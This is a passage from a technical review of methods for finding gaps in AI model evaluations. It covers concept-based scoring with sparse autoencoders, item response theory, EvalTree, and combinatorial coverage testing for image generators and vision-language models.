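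Bohacek and colleagues say in their conference summary that the method rediscovered known weaknesses such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The evidence for this is weak. None of the ten benchmarks tests refusals, so a low score for "politely reject" shows only that Llama tended to get the answer wrong when that feature was active, not that it refuses badly. Perhaps the question contained offensive material, or Llama declined to answer. Likewise, the good score for programming doesn't show that Llama programs well, since none of the ten tests programming.

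The results on time are more convincing because they recur. When Bohacek and colleagues analyzed Llama's answers with Gemma's activations and dictionary, "dates and numeric sequences" was among the worst concepts. "Time-related words" scored badly for Qwen3-4B, as did "dates" when the model was tested on MMLU. But "months of the year" was one of the best concepts for Mistral 7B.

*STaD* (2026), which breaks tasks into named skills, suggests that "time" is too broad a label. The models it tested scored between 0.42 and 0.71 on arithmetic with durations, but only 0.16 to 0.23 on calendar arithmetic and 0.02 to 0.14 on putting events in order. These results would be more useful to a developer than a low score for "time-related words".

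Some of the other results are hard to use. Qwen3-4B's worst concepts on SWE-Bench included "truth" and "prepositions". DeepSeek's model scored well on LaTeX code and on the word "Alternatively", which it uses to introduce another line of reasoning. It scored badly on multi-digit numbers and boxed numerical answers. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that the model has learned the form of mathematical reasoning better than the substance. That is possible, but questions with long numbers may just be harder.

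### Is it the concept or the question?

A concept can get a low score just because it tends to appear in hard questions. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions, of which a model gets 90% right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 30% right. Dates appear in 10 of the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones, always with the same activation, and make no difference to the model. Its expected score on "dates" is

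$$\frac{10 \times 0.9 + 40 \times 0.3}{50} = 0.42$$

On the questions without dates, the model scores 0.78. Dates look like a serious weakness even though removing them wouldn't change a single answer.

The same thing can happen between benchmarks. Llama gets 42.7% of MATH right, so a concept that appears only in MATH will tend to score about 0.43, while one that appears only in an easier benchmark will score higher.

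One remedy is to estimate how hard each question is from the results of many models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this with a formula that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also applies to language models. With a single ability, it is

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(a_j\theta_m + d_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid function as in the image method, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $d_j$ is higher for easier questions, and $a_j$ shows how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If $a_j$ and $\theta_m$ are both 1, the model has an 88% chance on a question with $d_j = 1$ and a 27% chance on one with $d_j = -2$.

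A tester could then subtract these expected results from the actual ones before calculating the concept score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}\,\big(m_b(i) - P_i\big)}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

In the example with dates, the adjusted score would be about 0. But because the adjusted score measures weaknesses relative to other models, it can hide a real weakness that all the models share. If every model is bad at ordering events, the formula will treat those questions as difficult, and no model will seem to have a problem with time.

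These estimates are practical to make. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted a version with several abilities to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. This version was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a prediction based on the model's average benchmark score. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

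Ai2's results also bear on BBQ, one of the ten benchmarks in the Competency Gaps study. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. A low score on a concept that is common in BBQ could therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than bias. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that benchmark scores often overstate ability because they hide the mix of skills that a task requires.

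Another approach is to write new questions at different levels of difficulty. *FailureScope* (2026) includes 396 easy, 412 medium and 290 hard tasks aimed at 15 groups of weaknesses. If a model fails even the easy tasks in a group, difficulty is less likely to explain the failures.

The most direct test is to change only the concept. Bohacek and colleagues tried this with the concept "foreign languages, names", on which Qwen3-4B had scored badly. They wrote a logic puzzle about two unnamed people and a second version that called them Omar and Mahmoud. Qwen3-4B solved the first version in 8 of 10 runs and the second in 3 of 10.

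This is the right kind of experiment, but it is very small. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers also used only one puzzle and compared foreign names with no names, so adding names of any kind might have caused the difference. A better test would use many puzzles and include a version with common English names.

### A cut-off close to total failure

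The threshold for a model gap is 0.0067, so the model must get almost nothing right when the concept is active. A concept with a score of 0.2 wouldn't count as a gap, even if the model's average was 0.9. Guessing on questions with two possible answers gives an average score of 0.5. If a concept is active in ten benchmarks and one of them uses such questions, guessing on that benchmark alone should bring the concept's overall score to about 0.05 or more, well above the threshold.

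With such a strict threshold, model gaps should be rare. But when Bohacek and colleagues compared their method with others, they reported more than 8,000 model gaps for Llama and more than 10,000 for Gemma, which is over 60% of Gemma's 16,104 concepts. Either the comparison used a looser threshold or many of the concepts are active in only a few questions. Gemma answers 5.3% of MATH questions correctly, so if a concept is active in two typical MATH questions, Gemma has about a 90% chance of failing both, which gives the concept a score of 0. For the three models added in the longer version, the researchers chose their examples from concepts active in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions. Every use of the method should have a minimum like this.

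The large number of gaps also undermines the comparison with AutoDetect, because a method that flagged every category would find every real weakness. In AutoDetect, language models write test questions, adapt them to the weaknesses they find and grade the answers. AutoDetect found Llama weak in 43 of 116 categories. Competency Gaps flagged 42 of those, but it also flagged all 73 others. For Gemma, it flagged all 116.

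This happens because a category seems to count as weak if any of its matched concepts is a gap. If 62% of concepts are gaps, a category with five independent concepts has a $1 - 0.38^5$, or about 99%, chance of containing at least one.

### Stability

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the questions each time. The standard deviation was 0.014 for performance scores and 0.025 for coverage scores, so the scores don't depend much on which of these questions are included.

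The actual uncertainty is larger, because runs that each keep 80% of the same question set overlap heavily. For a simple average, the standard deviation between such runs is only about half the usual standard error. Both figures are at least twice the threshold of 0.0067. Scores very close to zero may vary less, but a concept near the threshold could easily be a gap in one run and not in the next. A figure for the whole dictionary can also hide much larger variation in rare concepts.

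A second check removed the 100 questions most closely associated with Llama's 100 highest-scoring concepts, and the median performance score fell by 0.6% on average. Doing the same for the 100 lowest-scoring concepts raised it by 1.3%. For Gemma, the changes were −0.8% and +0.5%. These changes are in the expected direction, but that is likely whatever the concepts mean, because the questions associated with high-scoring concepts are mostly ones the model got right, and removing correct answers lowers an average.

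The experiment with Gemma's dictionary is more informative. The scores had a similar distribution and median, and some of the best and worst concepts were also similar. This suggests the results aren't specific to one autoencoder, though the researchers picked the matching examples from thousands of concepts. It also suggests the scores depend largely on the content of the questions, since Gemma's activations contain no information about how Llama processed them.

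Using another model's dictionary can also help with concepts the tested model never learned. For instance, if Llama had no representation of palindromes, Gemma's dictionary might still have an entry for them.

### Grouping questions by skill

When people sort a benchmark's questions into topics by hand, the topics are usually too broad to show what a model gets wrong. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the process and produces labels at several levels of detail. On MATH, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

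EvalTree has a language model describe the skill that each question requires. Another model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers. A clustering algorithm then divides the questions into groups with similar descriptions, and keeps dividing those groups until each contains a single question. This produces a tree, and a language model names each group in it by summarizing the groups below.

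To find weaknesses, the program starts at the top of the tree and checks whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. It reports a group if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also below the threshold. Otherwise it continues down the tree. So if a model is good at basic arithmetic but bad at abstract algebra, the program should report abstract algebra instead of algebra as a whole.

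The significance test takes the number of questions into account. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model gets 6 of 20 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would do this badly about 5.8% of the time, so at the usual 5% level the group doesn't count as a weakness. With 12 of 40 right, the accuracy is again 30%, but the probability is only 0.8%, so the group does count. The Competency Gaps score doesn't distinguish between these two cases. But EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests, so some of the weaknesses it reports will be due to chance.

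Zeng and colleagues also tested whether EvalTree, their method, could recover weaknesses they had planted. They wrote down ten weaknesses and generated artificial results in which an imaginary model did worse on the matching questions. EvalTree usually did better than two earlier methods, QualEval and TextDiff. QualEval sorts questions into a single list of skills, and TextDiff prompts a language model to say what distinguishes some failures from some successes. A TextDiff prompt in *TIDE* (2026) requires an exact number of weaknesses, so the language model has to come up with that many even if there are fewer.

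A similar test would be useful for Competency Gaps. An experimenter could lower the scores on questions about dates and count the unrelated concepts that the method also flags because they appear in the same questions.

There is also evidence that finding weaknesses with EvalTree is useful in practice. When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on artificial questions aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found, the model's accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when they trained it on general mathematics questions.

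| | Topics chosen by people | EvalTree | Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a question counts | It belongs to the topic | A language model thinks it requires the skill | The feature is active in its text |
| Can one question count for several items? | Sometimes | Only for one branch of the tree | Yes |
| Can it find what a benchmark lacks? | Yes, if the list includes it | No | Yes, if the dictionary includes it |
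| Allowance for few questions | Up to the tester | Significance test | None in the score |

EvalTree is the better choice for finding model gaps, because a skill that a question requires is more likely to explain a failure than a concept that merely appears in the question. Even so, a model may score lower on one skill than another only because the questions are harder. The trigonometry questions in MATH, for example, may be harder than the counting questions for any model. EvalTree can't find skills that a benchmark fails to test, because it builds its tree from the benchmark's own questions. Competency Gaps is more useful for finding benchmark gaps because its concept dictionary doesn't come from the benchmark.

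With either method, counting weaknesses is a poor way to compare models. When Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on their five models, it produced 71 different lists of weaknesses for Llama as the threshold varied, but only 4 for Gemma, which did far worse on MATH. If a model fails almost everywhere, EvalTree can stop near the top of the tree and report one very broad weakness.

EvalTree has also exposed a gap that came from how voters judged the answers, rather than from the model or the choice of questions. Zeng and colleagues used it to rank 64 models on different kinds of Chatbot Arena conversation. In a group about communication in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

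## Covering combinations of concepts with few tests

A benchmark can cover two concepts separately but hardly ever combine them, as MMLU does with "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict". Testing every combination is rarely possible, because each new concept multiplies the number of combinations. Combinatorial interaction testing, a technique from software engineering, covers every combination of a few concepts at a time, which takes far fewer tests.

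### How many settings does it take to cause a fault?

The technique relies on the observation that most faults in ordinary programs appear when one or two settings have particular values, whatever the other settings are. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Kuhn and colleagues analyzed fault reports from several software projects and found that testing every pair of settings could detect over 70% of the faults, and testing every group of three could detect about 90%. A similar study found that testing every group of six was enough to detect nearly all faults.

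In this research, a single setting accounted for 29 to 82% of faults, pairs for 6 to 47% and groups of three for 2 to 19%. The faults were in hand-written programs, so these figures are a reason to try the method on generative models but don't show that it works on them.

### Sixteen prompts for 160 pairs

Suppose a tester wants to know how well an image generator follows prompts for simple scenes. Each prompt specifies five *factors*, and each factor has four possible *values*:

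| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Object | cup, chair, ball, umbrella |
| Color | red, blue, green, yellow |
| Number | one, two, four, twelve |
| Position | left, right, center, in a row |
| Background | beach, forest, street, snow |

This makes 4⁵ = 1,024 different prompts. A *t-way combination* gives values to $t$ of the factors. "Red" with "cup" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and adding "two" makes it a triple. With $k$ factors of $v$ values each, the number of t-way combinations is

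$$\binom{k}{t} \times v^t$$

There are 10 ways to choose two of the five factors, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160 pairs. There are also 10 ways to choose three factors, each with 64 combinations of values, for a total of 640 triples.

*t-way coverage* is the share of valid combinations that appear in a set of tests or data $D$:

$$\text{CC}^t(D) = \frac{\text{t-way combinations that appear in } D}{\text{all valid t-way combinations}}$$

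A single prompt contains 10 of the 160 pairs, so its 2-way coverage is about 6%. In a study of ordinary software, Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and concluded that t-way coverage predicts how many faults a suite finds.

A *covering array* is a compact set of tests with 100% t-way coverage. Each cell in this table completes one prompt, and together the 16 prompts cover every pair:

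| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cup** | one, left, beach | two, center, snow | four, in a row, forest | twelve, right, street |
| **Chair** | two, right, forest | one, in a row, street | twelve, center, beach | four, left, snow |
| **Ball** | four, center, street | twelve, left, forest | one, right, snow | two, in a row, beach |
| **Umbrella** | twelve, in a row, snow | four, right, beach | two, left, street | one, center, forest |

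The top left cell, for example, stands for one red cup on the left of a beach scene. Each number, position and background appears once in every row and column, so it occurs with every object and every color. The four prompts that ask for twelve objects also have four different positions and backgrounds, and this pattern holds for every other value. Each of the 160 pairs therefore occurs exactly once. Sixteen prompts chosen at random would cover only about 64% of the pairs on average.

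Covering every pair takes at least 16 prompts, because there are 16 pairs of object and color and each prompt contains only one of them. By the same reasoning, covering all the triples takes at least 64 prompts, and it can be done with exactly 64. Factors with many values therefore require many prompts. Pairing every object with every number in NumBench would take at least twice as many prompts as its core set contains.

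The 16 prompts cover only 160 of the 640 triples, or 25%. If a model fails whenever a prompt specifies twelve objects arranged in a row, the prompt for twelve red umbrellas can reveal it. But if the model fails only on twelve blue chairs, none of the 16 will, because the only prompt with a blue chair asks for just one. When the model fails on a prompt, the cause could be any of the prompt's 10 pairs or a larger combination, and the tester has to change one factor at a time to find out which.

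One picture per prompt may not be enough. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) point out that faults in machine-learning systems don't always recur. For the same prompt, an image generator may succeed from one starting noise pattern and fail from another.

### Impossible combinations and continuous features

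One object can't form a row, so the pair "one" and "in a row" is invalid. Excluding it leaves 159 pairs, 628 triples and 960 full prompts. Deleting the prompt for one blue chair in a row would also remove nine valid pairs that appear in no other prompt. Two prompts can replace it, one for a single blue chair on the left of a street and one for two blue chairs in a row on a street. The array then has 17 prompts and covers every valid pair.

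A rule can also exclude a triple without excluding any pairs. Qin and colleagues give the example of a program that runs with three operating systems, three browsers, two types of network and two databases. One browser can't use one type of network on Linux, which rules out 2 of the 36 configurations. Every pair is still possible, and nine tests cover all the pairs.

For a generative model, testers should exclude only impossible combinations, not unusual ones. Umbrellas in snow may be rare in photographs, but a model should still be able to draw them. Excluding rare combinations raises the coverage percentage by shortening the list of combinations to test, and it removes prompts that could reveal something the model can't draw.

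Features such as brightness and size have no natural list of values, so testers cut them into ranges. Cody and colleagues divided images into four equal groups by average brightness. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) used a clustering algorithm to cut each continuous feature into five ranges. Any such division is partly arbitrary. If brightness from 0 to 100 is cut into four equal ranges, 24 and 26 count as different values but 1 and 24 count as the same. Using more ranges usually lowers the coverage of the same tests, because there are more pairs of values to cover. Five features have 160 pairs with four ranges each and 640 with eight.

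### Combinations in use but not in training or testing

A tester may care less about all possible combinations than about those people actually use. In 2021, Lanus and colleagues introduced *set-difference coverage*, the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. For datasets $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\text{SDCC}^t(A,B) = \frac{|A^t \setminus B^t|}{|A^t|}$$

where $A^t$ and $B^t$ are the t-way combinations that appear in each dataset, and $A^t \setminus B^t$ contains those in $A$ but not in $B$. Despite the name, a high value means a large gap.

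Suppose the training pictures show a red cup on a beach, a blue ball in snow and a green chair in a forest. Users ask for a red cup in snow and a blue ball in snow. Every object, color and background in their requests appears in the training data, so the 1-way difference is 0. But two of the six pairs in the requests, "cup" with "snow" and "red" with "snow", are new, so the 2-way difference is 33%. In the other direction, five of the nine training pairs (56%) are missing from the requests.

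If $B$ is the test suite instead of the training data, the missing pairs show which prompts to add. The measure gives every pair the same weight, however many users requested it, so it makes sense to sort the missing pairs by how often people use them.

Cody and colleagues tried this on a classifier they had trained on upright MNIST digits, using rotated digits as the new data. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region on a map that places similar images near each other. They called a rotated image "uncovered" if at least one of its six pairs of factor values never occurred in the upright images.

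| Rotation | Pairs in rotated images that upright ones lack | Pairs in upright images that rotated ones lack | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The classifier did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, so new combinations are a good guide to which images will be difficult. But the percentage of new pairs hardly changed with rotation, while accuracy on all the images fell from 95% at 15° to 17% at 90°. Only the reverse difference rose steadily as accuracy fell. The list of missing combinations is therefore more useful to a tester than the overall percentage.

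The results also depended on the choice of factors. Rotating a digit barely affects its brightness and doesn't change which digit it is. When Cody and colleagues left out the map region, they found no correlation between coverage and error. A tester who omits the factor that matters can get a reassuring result from data the model handles badly.

Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. But Li and colleagues criticized coverage of neurons, and Cody and colleagues' experiment measured features of the data. The experiment also changed only the rotation, so any measure that rises with the angle would track the errors.

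Cody and Freeman looked for a more general pattern in six datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and cars. For each, they calculated the share of training combinations missing from the correctly classified test items and from the misclassified ones. The two shares usually differed, by amounts that varied across datasets. Some of this difference comes from the sizes of the groups. One classifier was right on 92% of the rice data, which leaves about 60 misclassified items in a test set of 762. A group that small will lack many combinations whichever items it contains.

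They also tried replacing the original features with learned ones that bring items of the same class closer together. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the best of three learning methods separated correct from incorrect answers at least as well as the original features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they picked the best method separately for each comparison and learned the features from all the data, including the test labels.

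Set-difference coverage can also guide data collection. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) used it to choose which items people should label next, giving priority to items with combinations that the labeled data lacked. A version that also used the model's uncertainty had the best result in six comparisons, while an established method did in seven.

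### Learning the factors from data

Factors written by hand, like any concept list, are limited to what the tester thinks of. A *variational autoencoder* can instead learn factors from pictures. Its encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into a picture. Each number is a dimension of the *latent space* and may correspond to a property such as the thickness or slant of a handwritten digit. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a variational autoencoder describes every picture with the same few numbers. Training pushes these numbers towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centered on 0, which makes each dimension easy to divide into equally likely ranges.

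Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, used such ranges to define *manifold combination coverage*, the share of all combinations of ranges, one from each dimension, that the tests reach. They trained a variational autoencoder with eight dimensions on MNIST and divided each dimension into three equally likely ranges, with boundaries at about −0.43 and 0.43. This gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

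On a larger set of handwritten digits, images of a single digit covered between 14% and 30% of the combinations, while images of all ten digits covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage was about 73% whether the tests contained one digit or all ten. The new measure was much more closely associated with the identity of the digits, at 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for neuron coverage. These results are good evidence that the new measure responds to variety in a test set's content, but not that it predicts errors.

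Covering combinations of every dimension at once quickly becomes impossible. For several datasets, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, put the number of combinations at around 10⁸¹. Their method counts t-way combinations instead, and takes five steps:

1. Reject test inputs that look unlike the training data.
2. Encode the remaining inputs as points in the latent space.
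3. Ignore dimensions that hardly vary from one input to another.
4. Divide each remaining dimension into equally likely ranges.
5. Calculate the share of feasible t-way combinations that the tests cover.

The first step addresses a problem from their earlier paper, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), which found that existing coverage measures don't distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones. A tester could therefore raise coverage just by adding meaningless pictures.

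The last step needs a definition of "feasible". In a normal distribution with many dimensions, nearly all points lie within a certain range of distances from the center. A combination is feasible if at least one point with those values satisfies

$$r_{\text{in}} \le \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_k^2} \le r_{\text{out}}$$

where $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the point's coordinates and the two radii enclose a share of the distribution that the tester chooses, such as 99.99%.

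Dola and colleagues illustrate the method with four pictures for a model trained on simple shapes. The filter rejects one that is completely black. The autoencoder has ten dimensions, but only five carry information, and each of these has four ranges. The three remaining pictures cover 11 of the 20 single ranges, so 1-way coverage is 55%. Two more pictures, which the decoder can generate, can cover the other nine. Pairs of ranges are harder to cover because five dimensions with four ranges each have 160 pairs, as in the prompt example, and three pictures can cover at most 30 of them.

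Dola and colleagues report that test suites with higher Input Distribution Coverage contained more inputs that revealed faults. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of relationship in tests of image classifiers, but its shape varied widely between networks, so 70% coverage could mean thorough testing for one network and poor testing for another. They fitted a separate formula to each network to predict the share of its faults that a test set would find. The predictions tracked the actual results closely ($R^2$ of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but the typical error was 18 percentage points. Predictions based on deliberately altered copies of the network had half that error.

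### Generating tests from a covering array

*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents CIT4DNN, which divides each dimension of the latent space into ranges and builds a covering array from them. For each row of the array, it picks a point within that row's ranges and decodes it into a picture. In the main experiments, each dimension had 20 ranges, and covering every feasible triple of ranges took about 13,500 to 29,700 pictures, depending on the dataset. The largest array covered about 32 million triples because its latent space had 30 dimensions.

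Random sampling from the same latent space could also cover every triple, but it needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many pictures as CIT4DNN. CIT4DNN's advantage was much greater for rare inputs, taken from outside the most typical 99.99% of the latent space. It covered every triple in one to eight minutes, while an hour of random sampling covered only 85 to 97% of them, despite producing at least 543 million candidates per dataset.

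The researchers looked for faults by giving each picture to two networks trained for the same task and counting clear disagreements. The last column gives the "coverage" measure for image collections, calculated on the autoencoder's own pictures.

| Pictures | Disagreements, ordinary inputs | Disagreements, rare inputs | Real pictures with a generated one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% | 75% |
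| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% | 57% |
| Digits in street photographs | 18.6% | 24.6% | 77% |
| Airport runways | 12.9% | 17.0% | 90% |
| Simulated driving | 6.0% | 6.0% | 27% |

Rare inputs caused more disagreements in four of the five datasets, most of all for handwritten digits. But Dola and colleagues checked realism only for ordinary inputs, so some of the extra disagreements may come from unclear pictures. Byun and Rayadurgam found that unclear pictures can be a problem even with ordinary random sampling. When they inspected 1,000 generated digits that a classifier had apparently got wrong, only 663 were valid failures. The others were too confusing for people or had the wrong label.

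SINVAD, a method that searches specifically for faults, found 842 faults among ordinary handwritten digits in five hours. CIT4DNN, which doesn't search specifically for them, found 671 with one picture per row of the array and 1,339 with two. Generating the larger set took 50 seconds.

### Concepts missing from the latent space

Tests can cover a latent space fully and still miss concepts that the space lacks. If a variational autoencoder never learned to generate white paper, no point in its latent space decodes to white paper, so CIT4DNN can't produce a test for it. In the driving dataset, CIT4DNN covered every feasible triple, but only 27% of the real test pictures had a generated picture nearby. That percentage depends on how the measure defines "nearby", so it doesn't prove that the autoencoder lacks whatever the other 73% contain, but it suggests that some concepts may be missing.

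Input Distribution Coverage has a similar problem even though it can measure real pictures. Its filter also uses a variational autoencoder and may reject a picture of white paper as unlike the training data. The picture would then add nothing to coverage, and the missing concept wouldn't count as a gap.

A better generative model could describe more of the data, but it may miss the same concepts as the model under test if both learned from similar pictures. Hand-written factors and concept lists avoid this problem.

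## How well combination tests find failures

Qin and colleagues note that failures in ordinary programs typically involve only one or two settings, which is why covering arrays work well on them. Failures in generative models may often depend on three or more concepts at once, in which case a test of all pairs will miss many of them.

### Harder prompts: more concepts or stricter constraints

Early benchmarks for combinations made prompts harder by adding concepts. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) started with one object and added $k$ random concepts from eight categories, such as colors, textures and positions. GPT-4o turned each list into a prompt and answered a yes-or-no question about each concept in the resulting picture. A picture passed only if all $k + 1$ answers were yes. Scores fell steeply as $k$ rose. Several models scored below 25% at $k = 3$ and below 10% at $k = 4$.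 DALL·E 3, the best of the eight models, scored poorly at $k = 5$.

A score can fall as concepts are added even if the concepts don't interfere with one another. If a model gets each concept right 80% of the time, regardless of the others, it will get every concept right in 41% of pictures with four concepts (0.8⁴) and 17% of pictures with eight. To detect interference, a tester has to compare the actual score with the score expected from the separate success rates. Wu and colleagues left out concepts that were hard for models on their own, such as the number six, which makes it more likely that the combinations caused some of the failures.

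*Skill-Mix* (2023) had already used this approach for text. It picks $k$ skills at random from a list of $N$ and asks a language model for a text that uses all of them. The number of possible groups grows roughly like $N^k$. A list of 100 skills has 4,950 pairs but over 75 million groups of five, most of which can't have appeared in a model's training data. The kinds of skills can matter as well as the number. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) points out that two rhetorical skills may be easier to combine than one rhetorical and one logical skill.

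GenOlympiad, from October 2026, provides more recent evidence on image models. Hu and colleagues made its prompts hard by adding strict constraints instead of more objects. One prompt describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun, and another describes 23 dice that add up to 131. These prompts contain few concepts but are hard because of how the concepts relate.

| Percentage of prompts with every requirement met | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
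|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |
| Prompts that need a calculation | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |

GPT-6 Astra is a language model that drew each picture by writing a web page. It followed the prompts better than any image model, but its pictures scored lower for appearance than those of Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5. Rewriting the prompts helped GPT-Image-2.5 most with calculations, where its score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. Much of the difficulty with calculations seems to be working out what to draw, such as which numbers the dice should show. Rewriting didn't help with spatial reasoning.

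A covering array of objects, colors and numbers could miss all of these failures. To catch them, it would need a factor for the relation, such as where the needle points. We can't tell from GenOlympiad how common such failures are in everyday use, because Hu and colleagues chose prompts that current models tend to get wrong.

### Predicting averages from one or two changes

Research on classifiers tests the few-factor assumption more directly. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of five image and language classifiers after one or two changes to the input, such as blur and added brightness, then predicted the accuracy after three or four. If changes act independently, their accuracies can be multiplied. A classifier that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three.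 Because changes often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a statistical model on the results for one and two changes. Its error was below 7% when they averaged over groups of combinations.

Tests of one or two changes can give a good estimate of average accuracy with three or four, but the average doesn't show which inputs fail.

### Failures that single changes don't reveal

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, examined individual inputs in much more detail. They tested four vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 1,500 questions. They altered each picture in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typos, neighboring keys pressed by mistake, scanning errors such as "3" for "e", spacing or punctuation, and capital letters). They applied each change at four strengths, which gave 20 altered versions of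 each picture and 20 of each question. Pairing every altered picture with every altered question gave 400 joint changes. Including the original and the 40 single changes, each model answered 441 versions of every question, and the four models gave about 2.6 million answers in total.

On average, the effects of the changes add up. Qwen3-VL was right on 75.6% of the original questions, 74.3% of those with a single change and 73.0% of those with a joint change. The loss doubled from 1.3 to 2.6 points, as it would if changing the picture and changing the question had separate effects. The other three models show nearly the same pattern.

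The results for individual questions are less reassuring. For each model, Wan and Wang selected the questions it answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes, then checked how many it got wrong under a joint change.

| Model | Questions that passed all single changes | Wrong answers among their joint tests | Questions with at least one joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
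| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 26% |

A failure rate of 0.42% can affect 26% of the questions because each question has 400 joint tests. Failures also cluster in certain questions. If they had been scattered at random, about 81% of the Qwen3-VL questions would have had at least one. The affected questions averaged between six and seven failures each.

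In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained scanning errors, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made. On the same question, it passed all 25 tests that combined the strongest picture change with the strongest text change.

Random variation explains little of this. When Wan and Wang repeated every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests failed when repeated. They also reviewed 71 of the least certain failures by hand and judged 57 valid, so grading errors account for some failures but not most. All four models are small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may have different rates.

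### Why pairwise arrays found fewer failures

Few testers could afford 400 joint tests per question. Wan and Wang therefore checked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25, depending on which combinations came first:

| Order of testing | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
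| Strongest changes first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The learned order starts with the combinations on which the other models failed most often, as measured on different pictures. For BLIP-2, the learned order's lead over the strongest-first order could be due to chance.

Wan and Wang's covering arrays had four factors: the kind of picture change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. There are 25 pairs of picture change and text change, so an array needs at least 25 tests, and theirs had exactly 25. Each pair, such as blur with wrong keys, therefore appears in only one of its 16 combinations of strengths. If a question fails only with the strongest blur and the second-strongest key errors, the array has a 1 in 16 chance of including that test. The array can miss this failure despite full pairwise coverage,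 because the failure depends on all four factors.

The strongest-first order also tries roughly one test for each pair of changes, but at the highest strengths, where failures are more common. It beat the best of 64 arrays for every model. It still misses some failures, partly because the stronger text changes are new random edits that don't include the weaker ones. A model can handle the strongest typos in a question but fail on milder ones that happen to alter a more important word.

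The meaning of "pairwise" also depends on how the tester defines the factors. If each of the 20 altered pictures and 20 altered questions counts as one value, there are only two factors, and full pairwise coverage takes all 400 tests. The arrays did worse partly because they covered pairs of properties, such as "blur" and "strength 3 text change", instead of pairs of complete inputs.

These factors are corruptions of the input, not concepts. Corruptions can be ordered by strength, so a tester can reasonably guess that the strongest will do the most damage, but concepts such as "umbrella", "chair" and "ball" have no equivalent order. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pairwise coverage can be a poor guide to failures, but it doesn't show how well arrays of concepts would work for testing an image generator.

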